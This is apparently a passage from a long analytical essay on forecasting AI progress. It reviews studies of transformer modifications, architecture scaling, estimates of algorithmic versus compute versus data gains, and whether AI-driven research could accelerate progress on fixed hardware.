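The review's overall verdict is that Hanson did a little better than Yudkowsky. Several readers objected in the comments. One argued that two language models can hardly exchange knowledge except by training one on the other's output. Another thought Yudkowsky deserved the credit for expecting very general architectures. The review dates from 2023, before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and the faster pretraining progress of 2026, so the verdict on algorithms and compute could change.

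Hanson's best prediction was that AI designs would converge. He noted that most new technologies appear in a wide variety of styles before settling on one. Yudkowsky saw incompatible designs at AI conferences and thought the variety would keep improvements from spreading. Researchers did converge, first on neural networks and then on the transformer. But Hanson's favoured example of a promising approach was Cyc. He had correctly predicted a standard architecture from his general theory of technology, but he couldn't use the theory to tell which one it would be. Yudkowsky correctly predicted that Cyc would fail, but that was easier than naming the winner because most approaches fail.

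### Do published improvements survive a fair test?

By 2021, researchers had published dozens of supposed improvements to the transformer, but the leading models used few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text, roughly matching either the size of a 223-million-parameter baseline or the amount of computation it used, and tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

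Some of the ones that did help were minor changes, such as a different activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input). Others added parameters or made the model slower. The rest came from the codebase the team used for the tests, which suggests that implementation details matter a lot.

To check whether the inventors had tuned their methods better, the team tried 25 settings for one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its starting result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

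In hindsight, the test was also a fairly good predictor of which architectures would win, though researchers usually cite its result as a warning. The three lowest losses came from the Switch Transformer (1.758), another mixture-of-experts model (1.785) and an activation function called SwiGLU (1.789), against 1.838 for the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more parameters while needing nearly the same amount of computation. SwiGLU is now part of the standard design behind Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and mixture-of-experts is common in the largest open models. Shazeer helped to invent both and was on Narang's team, which may have favored them in the test, but other companies would hardly have adopted them for that reason.

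Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They also trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. The baseline's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 48.3%. Six modifications appeared to beat it by more than chance variation, but with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive. Only two still beat the baseline after a correction for the number of comparisons. The better of the two, Softpick, raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

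They then tried to train twelve of the modified versions at 3 billion parameters, alongside a new baseline. HybridNorm, the other survivor, broke down during training with all three seeds. The seven promising modifications that finished all still beat the baseline, but their order changed. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, while a combination of two older changes rose from seventh to first. Seven single runs are too few to establish how weakly rankings carry over. Still, the small tests were better at showing whether a change helped than which change would help most.

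This standard might also reject good ideas. The inventors of two of the changes that failed report gains from them in far larger models, and Zhao and colleagues admit that their version of one, HyperConnections, left out part of the original method. They also held the training settings fixed, so a change that needed different settings could not show its full value. In another case, replacing softmax with a function called sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore be a poor guide to the value of some new architectures.

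### How rankings change with size

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures over a much wider range, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained more than 100 models on the same web text, with the same number of training steps. These are some of the losses, where lower is better:

| Model size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Performer | Switch Transformer |
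|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 | 2.01 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 | 1.85 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.66 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 | 1.56 |
| Extra large | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | Not trained | 1.62 |

The smallest transformer has 16 million parameters and the largest 2.9 billion. At the smallest size, lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with a sliding filter that needs less compute, is only 0.03 behind. At the largest it is 0.26 behind and has almost stopped improving. The Performer, which approximates attention to avoid its n² computation, also gains little from size. Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale overall, though it was not the best at every size. A lab that chose its architecture from the first row would have had little reason to prefer the transformer to lightweight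 convolution.

The last column shows the opposite danger. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, led at the first four sizes and then got worse at the fifth. Tay and colleagues warned readers not to trust the fifth result, because they had scaled the model up poorly. A reader who ignored this warning would have dismissed mixture-of-experts just before it became common in large models. Testing at several sizes helps, but a bad result at full scale may come from the architecture or from how the lab trained it, and finding out which requires additional, expensive training runs.

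### The record of automated search

The Evolved Transformer is particularly relevant because a program designed it. In 2019, Google researchers started with a population of transformers, had a program mutate them and kept the variants that performed best. In Tay's comparison, the winner had a tiny lead over the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and lost it at the next. At the two largest sizes it used more compute and still did worse. In Narang's tests it did better than the ordinary transformer at language understanding, but it had a higher loss, ran more slowly and scored 10.8 on summarisation, where the ordinary transformer scored 17.8.

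Automated search has done better with small parts. Swish, an activation function that came from a 2017 search at Google, made little difference to the loss when Narang and colleagues used it alone. Shazeer combined it by hand with a gate, a second calculation that controls how much of the first passes through, to make SwiGLU, which was one of the clearest successes in Narang's study. ReLU², another activation function, came from a later search. In Zhao's tests it helped slightly at both model sizes, although the gain at 1.2 billion parameters was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

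A likely reason is that search needs thousands of trials, so it runs them on small models and finds designs that work well at that size. A simple part has fewer ways to fail when the model grows. An AI looking for architectures on existing hardware would face the same problem. It might propose much better candidates than random mutation does, but it would still need compute for experiments to find out which ones work well at full size.

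### The proposed successors

State-space models are the best-known alternatives to attention. They keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with each token, as a recurrent network does, but their simpler update rule allows training to run in parallel. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. However, a fixed-size summary must discard details that attention could still retrieve from any earlier token.

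Developers have mostly responded by combining transformers and state-space models. Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21 Labs, uses attention in one of every eight layers and a state-space design called Mamba in the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses a related design that needs less compute than attention in three-quarters of its layers. Some open models use such hybrids, especially for long documents, but pure state-space models have not replaced the transformer in the most advanced systems. TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) attributes the transformer's lead to its record of improving smoothly with more data, parameters and compute.

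Mixture-of-experts has done best, and it succeeded as part of the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues listed an early mixture-of-experts system, built around LSTMs, among the systems their transformer beat in 2017. Researchers later put the same idea into the transformer's feed-forward layers. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model when it appeared in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. By September 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* covered 102 models, which readers can compare by their attention mechanisms and other parts that vary. Anthropic and OpenAI publish much less about their designs, so outsiders can't say exactly how far the leading closed models have moved from the original transformer.

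Many well-informed people expect a new architecture. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that another architecture can be found that would bring as big a gain as the move from LSTMs to transformers. Shazeer joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead its architecture research. In August, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reported that Jerry Tworek, once among OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, had concluded that it had not led to human-level AI. He and a former model leader at Google are now working on a next-generation architecture.

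These people are committing their careers to the forecast, but researchers have been trying to replace attention since at least 2019. 虎嗅网 also describes a growing consensus that larger pretraining runs bring diminishing returns and that the next model therefore can't just be a bigger transformer. At about that time, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling several times faster than before. Experts can evidently agree about a method's limits and be wrong, even while they are working on the method.

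### The Frankle and Rush wager

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle is backing the transformer and Rush is betting against it.

With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. On a question about the same matter that opened in 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance rose from 72% with 13 forecasters to 90% with 16 and then 98% with 19. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, were less sure. The price in its market *Is attention all you need?* was 64% in 2026, up from 56% in an earlier snapshot.

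Part of that gap probably comes from the vagueness of "Transformer-like". One trader asked how a hybrid such as Jamba would count. A state-space model, written out over a whole text, is mathematically close to a simplified form of attention, so a generous judge could accept almost any plausible successor. This makes Frankle's side of the bet safer but the result less informative about how much architectures will change. Another trader stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers to shift their effort from architecture to reinforcement learning, a forecast that has held up fairly well so far.

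### Some advance, which advance, and how large

The record supports different levels of confidence in three kinds of prediction. People can usually predict that some advance will come in a general direction. Before 2017, researchers knew that sequential computation was a bottleneck, and several groups were working on it. But such predictions are safe mainly because they are vague. Altman's bet has no deadline, while Rush, whose bet did have one, will probably lose.

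Predicting which advance will win is much harder before anyone has tested the candidates. Hanson expected a standard architecture and favoured Cyc, and the transformer's inventors did not describe it as the basis for general-purpose AI. Judging by the two studies of modifications, even inventors with good results are usually wrong about how widely those results apply. Predictions are much more reliable after a controlled test. Narang's test identified SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts years before they became standard, using models that are tiny by today's standards. People have therefore shown much more ability to filter existing candidates than to foresee new ones.

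The size of an architecture's advantage is the hardest thing to predict. A small test of a modest change may correctly show whether it helps but rank it wrongly against other changes. The advantage of a large change depends on how people later use it. The 2017 transformer results were good enough to estimate how much compute the design would save in translation. They gave almost no basis for predicting GPT-3, which also required far more compute, far more text and a decision to spend money on both. Amodei may deserve more credit than anyone for anticipating GPT-3, but he was predicting the effect of scaling a known design and could learn from smaller versions that already existed.

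### The case for forecasting the trend

A forecaster might still predict the pace of AI progress without naming the inventions behind it, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a concrete case, a new algorithm called EfficientZero that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed perhaps four times as much. Yudkowsky thought that such a jump, if real, contradicted Christiano's expectation of fairly smooth progress.

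Christiano answered that he would have put the chance of anyone publishing this particular result far below 10%. But he guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the method of a year earlier, which had been about four times as efficient as the one before. After gains of 4-fold and 2-fold, another 4-fold gain is not shocking. Someone who had projected the geometric mean of the first two, about 2.8-fold, would have been wrong by a factor of 1.4. These figures were rough guesses made in conversation, and Christiano suspected that the last gain was larger. Part of the jump also came from the comparison with MuZero, which was not the best existing method for learning from so few frames.

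Whether the reply works in general depends on whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field makes 100 independent improvements a year, each adding about 1% to efficiency, give or take 1%. Together they multiply efficiency by about 2.7, with a typical error of only 10%, even if nobody can name one of the improvements in advance. Now suppose that progress comes from a single kind of breakthrough, which multiplies efficiency by 20 and has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Over a decade there is a 35% chance of no breakthrough, a 39% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would multiply efficiency by at least 400. A forecast for the decade would therefore be nearly useless even if the average rate of breakthroughs were known exactly.

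Most successful modifications are small, which looks like the first case, though the transformer looks more like the second. Hanson expected the size of insights to follow a power law, with many small ones and a few large, and this seems about right. If so, a trend can hold for years and then break when a large insight arrives.

Yudkowsky drew out Christiano's assumption that the advance leading to transformative AI will come from a crowded area with heavy investment. Big jumps are rarer there because many people are already finding the smaller gains. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could come from a neglected area, as EfficientZero had. Christiano's view would probably fit automated research better, because large numbers of AI researchers could work on the neglected areas too and find improvements before they accumulate into a big jump. Progress might then be much faster than the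 old trend but also smoother, if there were enough compute to test what they found.

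## How much past progress came from compute, data and algorithms?

Forecasting the pace of AI progress requires measuring it, even if the forecaster doesn't name the inventions behind it. Researchers can estimate a model's training compute, but they have no unit for measuring algorithmic ideas. They therefore measure algorithmic progress as the improvement between two models that training compute doesn't explain. This remainder also includes the effects of better data and any errors in the compute estimates.

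### Measuring the remainder

In a hypothetical case, one lab trains a model in 2023 with 10^25 operations, and another lab matches its benchmark scores in 2025 with 2 × 10^24. The later model needs a fifth of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has risen 5-fold in two years, or about 2.2-fold a year.

Labs usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it. If the second lab really used 4 × 10^24 operations, the gain was 2.5-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. If it used 10^24, the gain was 10-fold, or 3.2-fold a year. Over five years, the lower rate compounds to 10-fold and the higher to 316-fold.

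The same mistake distorts the annual rate more when the models are closer together in time. If the models are t years apart, an error by a factor of k in the compute changes the annual rate by a factor of k^(1/t). A factor of two in the compute changes the annual rate by a factor of 1.4 if the models are two years apart, but by a factor of 4 if they are six months apart. Anson Ho, in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, found one published estimate of 30,000-fold a year, which came from a line fitted to a handful of models.

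Two models seldom have equal scores, so the researcher usually needs a scaling law to work out how much compute the older recipe would have required to match the newer model. Any error in the scaling law also affects the result.

### Estimates from 2-fold to 60-fold a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is 2.8-fold a year, and they put the total gain at 22,000-fold. (At 2.8-fold a year, a 22,000-fold gain takes 9.6 years, so the figures don't quite fit an eleven-year span.)

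Their model assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, so all labs have equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls this clearly false and accepts that a correction proposed by Parker Whitfill could reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives an example of how far labs can differ. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute, so a comparison of only these models would suggest that algorithms got worse.

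In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct progress over the same eleven years with experiments and got a lower rate, 2.1-fold a year. The 700-fold saving in matching GPT-2's loss works out to 2.5-fold a year, which is only slightly faster.

Estimates that include more of the training process are mostly higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.5-fold a year for the entire process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6-fold a year, using a combined benchmark score like the ECI. Ho's best guess in 2026 is 10-fold a year for all training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He warns that his estimate might change from day to day.

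The highest serious estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, an AI risk research institute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, based on a line through the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. A comment on the paper's LessWrong version objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any efficient successor would look like a breakthrough. The figure is useful for judging how little compute a follower needs to catch up, but it probably overstates how fast the best methods improve.

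| Estimate | What it measures | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Matching GPT-2's loss | Training time for one small model | Direct comparison | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | Statistical model | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark performance | Many benchmarks on one scale | About 6-fold |
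| Ho, 2026 | All training | Judgement from the literature | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a past model | Line through the most efficient models | 16- to 60-fold |

These rates imply very different splits of the credit for past progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. Effective compute is the product of training compute and the remainder, so the fair way to divide credit between them is by logarithms. If the remainder grew 2.1-fold a year, it accounts for 34% of the growth in effective compute, and training compute accounts for 66%. At 10-fold a year, the remainder's share is 62%, and across Ho's whole range it runs from 33% to 73%. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that algorithms contribute perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, in line with the higher estimates.

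### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning, so they don't omit a large second stage of training. A reply in the same thread points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

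In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude. He also said that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

If outsiders overestimated the newest models' compute, they underestimated the efficiency of Anthropic's methods. A forecaster who estimated that a model used 2 × 10^26 operations when it used 5 × 10^25 would understate its algorithmic efficiency by a factor of four. But the forecaster's estimate of how fast efficiency grew would be unaffected if they overestimated older models' compute by the same factor. An upper limit on compute that applies to most models isn't enough to tell whether the error was the same for older and newer models.

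Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his claim about algorithms, because a lab can use most of its chips for trial runs that find better methods, then train the released model with comparatively few operations. In that case, much of the progress that the estimates credit to algorithms would have depended on compute.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

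To find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its effect. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change from older to newer method | Compute saved |
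|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05-fold |

The combined savings were smaller than the product of the individual ones. Multiplying the separately measured effects of four components predicted that reverting all four would reduce efficiency 3.55-fold, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the same method predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. The team attributes the difference to the parts of a design being suited to each other. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a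 Model T, so swapping only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. A forecast that multiplied together the gains from an AI's discoveries, each tested separately, would have the same problem.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts, up to 3-fold for better datasets and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the improvements they tested, these come to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is 290 times as large.

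### Gains that grow with scale

The team looked for the missing factor by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each step of training changes the network, for every type of model. They estimated that 1.9 of the loss was irreducible and fitted power laws to the rest:

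LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

C is the training compute. An LSTM needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power of 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, to match the transformer's loss. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer with older versions of its components had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the increase from 0.067 to 0.093 came with the transformer itself.

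The other scale-dependent improvement was the move from the 2020 advice about model size to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the benefit, without training new models. The two rules perform about equally well near the scale of the 2020 experiments, but at larger scales the 2020 advice does increasingly worse because it trains too large a model on too little data. The estimate assumes that developers followed the published advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

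Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, the gains are:

| Improvement | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total, down from 91% in an earlier version described in *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. The remaining gap to 22,000-fold is a factor of 6.5, which may come from better data, many small inventions or errors in the slopes.

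Errors in the slopes could easily be that large. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still agreeing at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent many years learning to tune transformers and have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than the total, because it held in all of these variations.

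It may even be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also varies with the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Nobody invents anything after the first model, so a growth rate measured against an old baseline can stay high for years after invention has stopped.

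### When compute stops growing

Two toy models show why this matters on existing hardware. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T training compute and C, from here on, effective compute. In one model, C = A·T, so better algorithms raise C by the same factor at every scale. In the other, C = min(A, T)·T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms stop raising C once A exceeds T.

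| Stage | A | T | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms and compute both grow tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Only algorithms grow tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compute catches up | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The two models give the same results as long as algorithms and compute grow together, as they have for the past decade. In the second row, a researcher looking back would measure a tenfold efficiency gain under either model. The models differ only when compute stops growing, which is the situation the forecast is about. An AI that then improved algorithms tenfold would raise effective compute tenfold under one model and leave it unchanged under the other.

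The min model is unrealistically pessimistic. In it, efficiency rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises only 2.4-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers would also have raised efficiency even if compute had not grown. Forethought reports, from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Holding compute constant therefore lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, though, so progress measured from after the switch would be much slower.

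*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further by modeling algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute. The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by construction, so it can't be evidence against one, but it does show how much a forecast can depend on a single assumption about the past.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the correction for scale dependence is small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. Part of this gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove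 that part, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The correction therefore lowers the growth rate, measured in logarithms, by about a quarter.

The correction is much smaller than Gundlach's because the baseline is newer. A comparison with last year's methods includes one year's growth in compute, while a comparison with LSTMs includes a decade's. Davidson guesses that the reports of 10-fold annual gains at AI companies come from comparisons with recent methods. If so, they are much better evidence about existing hardware than the historical estimates. But companies have not published the retrained comparison, which would settle the matter cheaply.

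Recent progress also fits poorly with a strong dependence on growing compute. Ho notes that capabilities have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Anthropic's disclosure supports the same conclusion, unless the models trained with more than 10^26 operations account for most of the improvement.

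### Does finding the big improvements take large runs?

A self-improving AI would have to find new methods, which is harder if they look useless in small tests. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help both small and large models, from compute-dependent advances, which do little for small models, or even harm them, and become valuable only in large runs.

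Josephson's team tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up computation on the chip without reducing the number of operations, so a strict measure of algorithmic efficiency would exclude it. Josephson puts the gain from the transformer at 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, is another compute-dependent advance, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value only became clear later.

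The team based the classification partly on its reading of the literature, because it did not test the same methods at several sizes. Nearly all of the compute-dependent advances it found were the transformer or its derivatives, so using them to predict the next breakthrough is close to predicting from a single case.

Davidson disagrees with Josephson, arguing that researchers can test a method at several small sizes and extrapolate. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer projects can now afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that the leading labs' "small" experiments may use hundreds of H100 chips, an enormous amount of compute by the standards of a few years ago. This is a good answer about past progress, but it weakens the case against progress on existing hardware, because a lab that stops adding chips can still run experiments of that size on the chips it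 has.

DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the difference between needing a lot of compute and needing more every year. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which also used better chips. Josephson attributes most of this reduction to compute-dependent methods such as mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek had much less compute than the American labs, but enough for these methods to work. Similarly, an AI confined to the chips of 2026 could use any method that improves results in the largest runs those chips can support.

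Another reply is that the labs' record may exaggerate how much progress has to depend on scale, because it reflects what researchers chose to look for. For a decade, labs expected several times more compute each year, so they had good reason to prefer methods that improve with scale. A method whose benefit stayed the same at every scale was less attractive, and one that worked well only in small models was useless to them. With constant compute, researchers would search for different methods.

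The public contest to train a small GPT-2 gives this some support, since its contributors found a 15-fold saving at one tiny scale. But they started from a recipe that nobody had optimised for speed, so a frontier lab should expect a smaller saving.

Forethought argues in its notes that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worth finding, past gains are a poor guide to how many methods are available at today's scale. There might be many more than there were at 10^18 operations, or almost none left. Because this removes evidence on both sides, it is a reason for wider uncertainty more than for optimism.

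### How much of the remainder is data?

*Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, by Beren Millidge, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain, because most of them came from better data. Models used to learn from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite the text, and use models to write more of it, focusing on tasks that matter to customers or appear in benchmarks. Ho supports Millidge's argument by pointing out that AI companies spend billions of dollars on data and training environments, and that Surge AI, which supplies them with human-made data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

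A case from seven years of progress shows how the parts might fit together. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
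|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code optimised for the particular chips and model | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Byrnes chose these factors to match the total, so they show only that his explanation is possible. The factor for data is at least plausible. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from a carefully selected collection of educational text, which gives it an advantage in a test of knowledge. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

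Byrnes thinks that learning algorithms have improved less than 10-fold since the transformer, or roughly 30% a year. Methods for handling long texts also matter, but Byrnes doesn't know how to quantify them. Reinforcement learning and image processing gave models new abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure. Code optimisation is ongoing, but its possible gains are limited.

Byrnes also suspects that insiders count some of this effort twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that efficiency was growing about 4-fold a year, which would be about 16,000-fold over seven years. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because they are hard to connect, the share of their computing power it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then raise the share back to 60%. If the company reports this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as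 extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

The commenter who cited Gopher also disputes the low figure for algorithms, crediting the Muon optimiser alone with about a 2-fold gain and listing several other advances from recent open models. Byrnes's estimate allows roughly another 2-fold gain for everything that Gundlach's experiments left out, so Muon would account for all of it.

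An experiment can separate the effects of data and algorithms by combining old and new versions of each. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, and datasets from GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and better-filtered collection. They found that data contributed most of the improvement, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

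The measured gain from better data depends heavily on which datasets are compared. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study whose developers claim a 10-fold gain for their own dataset, although most of the older web datasets it tested differed by no more than 3-fold. The gain can also depend on scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is plentiful, because a large enough model can learn something even from poor text. An AI that chose its data with small experiments might therefore throw away text that a full-scale run could have used.

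Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can save even more compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Ho concludes that both data and scale-dependent algorithms were important, but isn't sure that these explanations fully account for the measured progress.

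### Can an AI supply its own data?

If most of the remainder came from data, an AI might be able to improve its successor by improving the training data, without inventing an architecture as important as the transformer. Some of this work is already automated. For instance, the UltraFineWeb filter is a small model trained to predict which pages will help other models learn.

Distillation is less promising than its savings suggest, because it trains a model to imitate a better one. It helps a model that uses little compute catch up with one that uses more, but the best model in the world has no better model to imitate. One way around this is to let the model reason for a long time and then train it to reach the same answers quickly, though this too works best where a program can check the answers.

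AI could probably contribute most to training environments, the sets of automatically scored tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built even the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came only from further training of that model. Better environments and more reinforcement-learning compute both contributed, but too little is public to tell how much each added. A model that can write software can write many coding tasks and the tests that score them. It is much harder to write a program that scores the quality of a business plan or a research direction.

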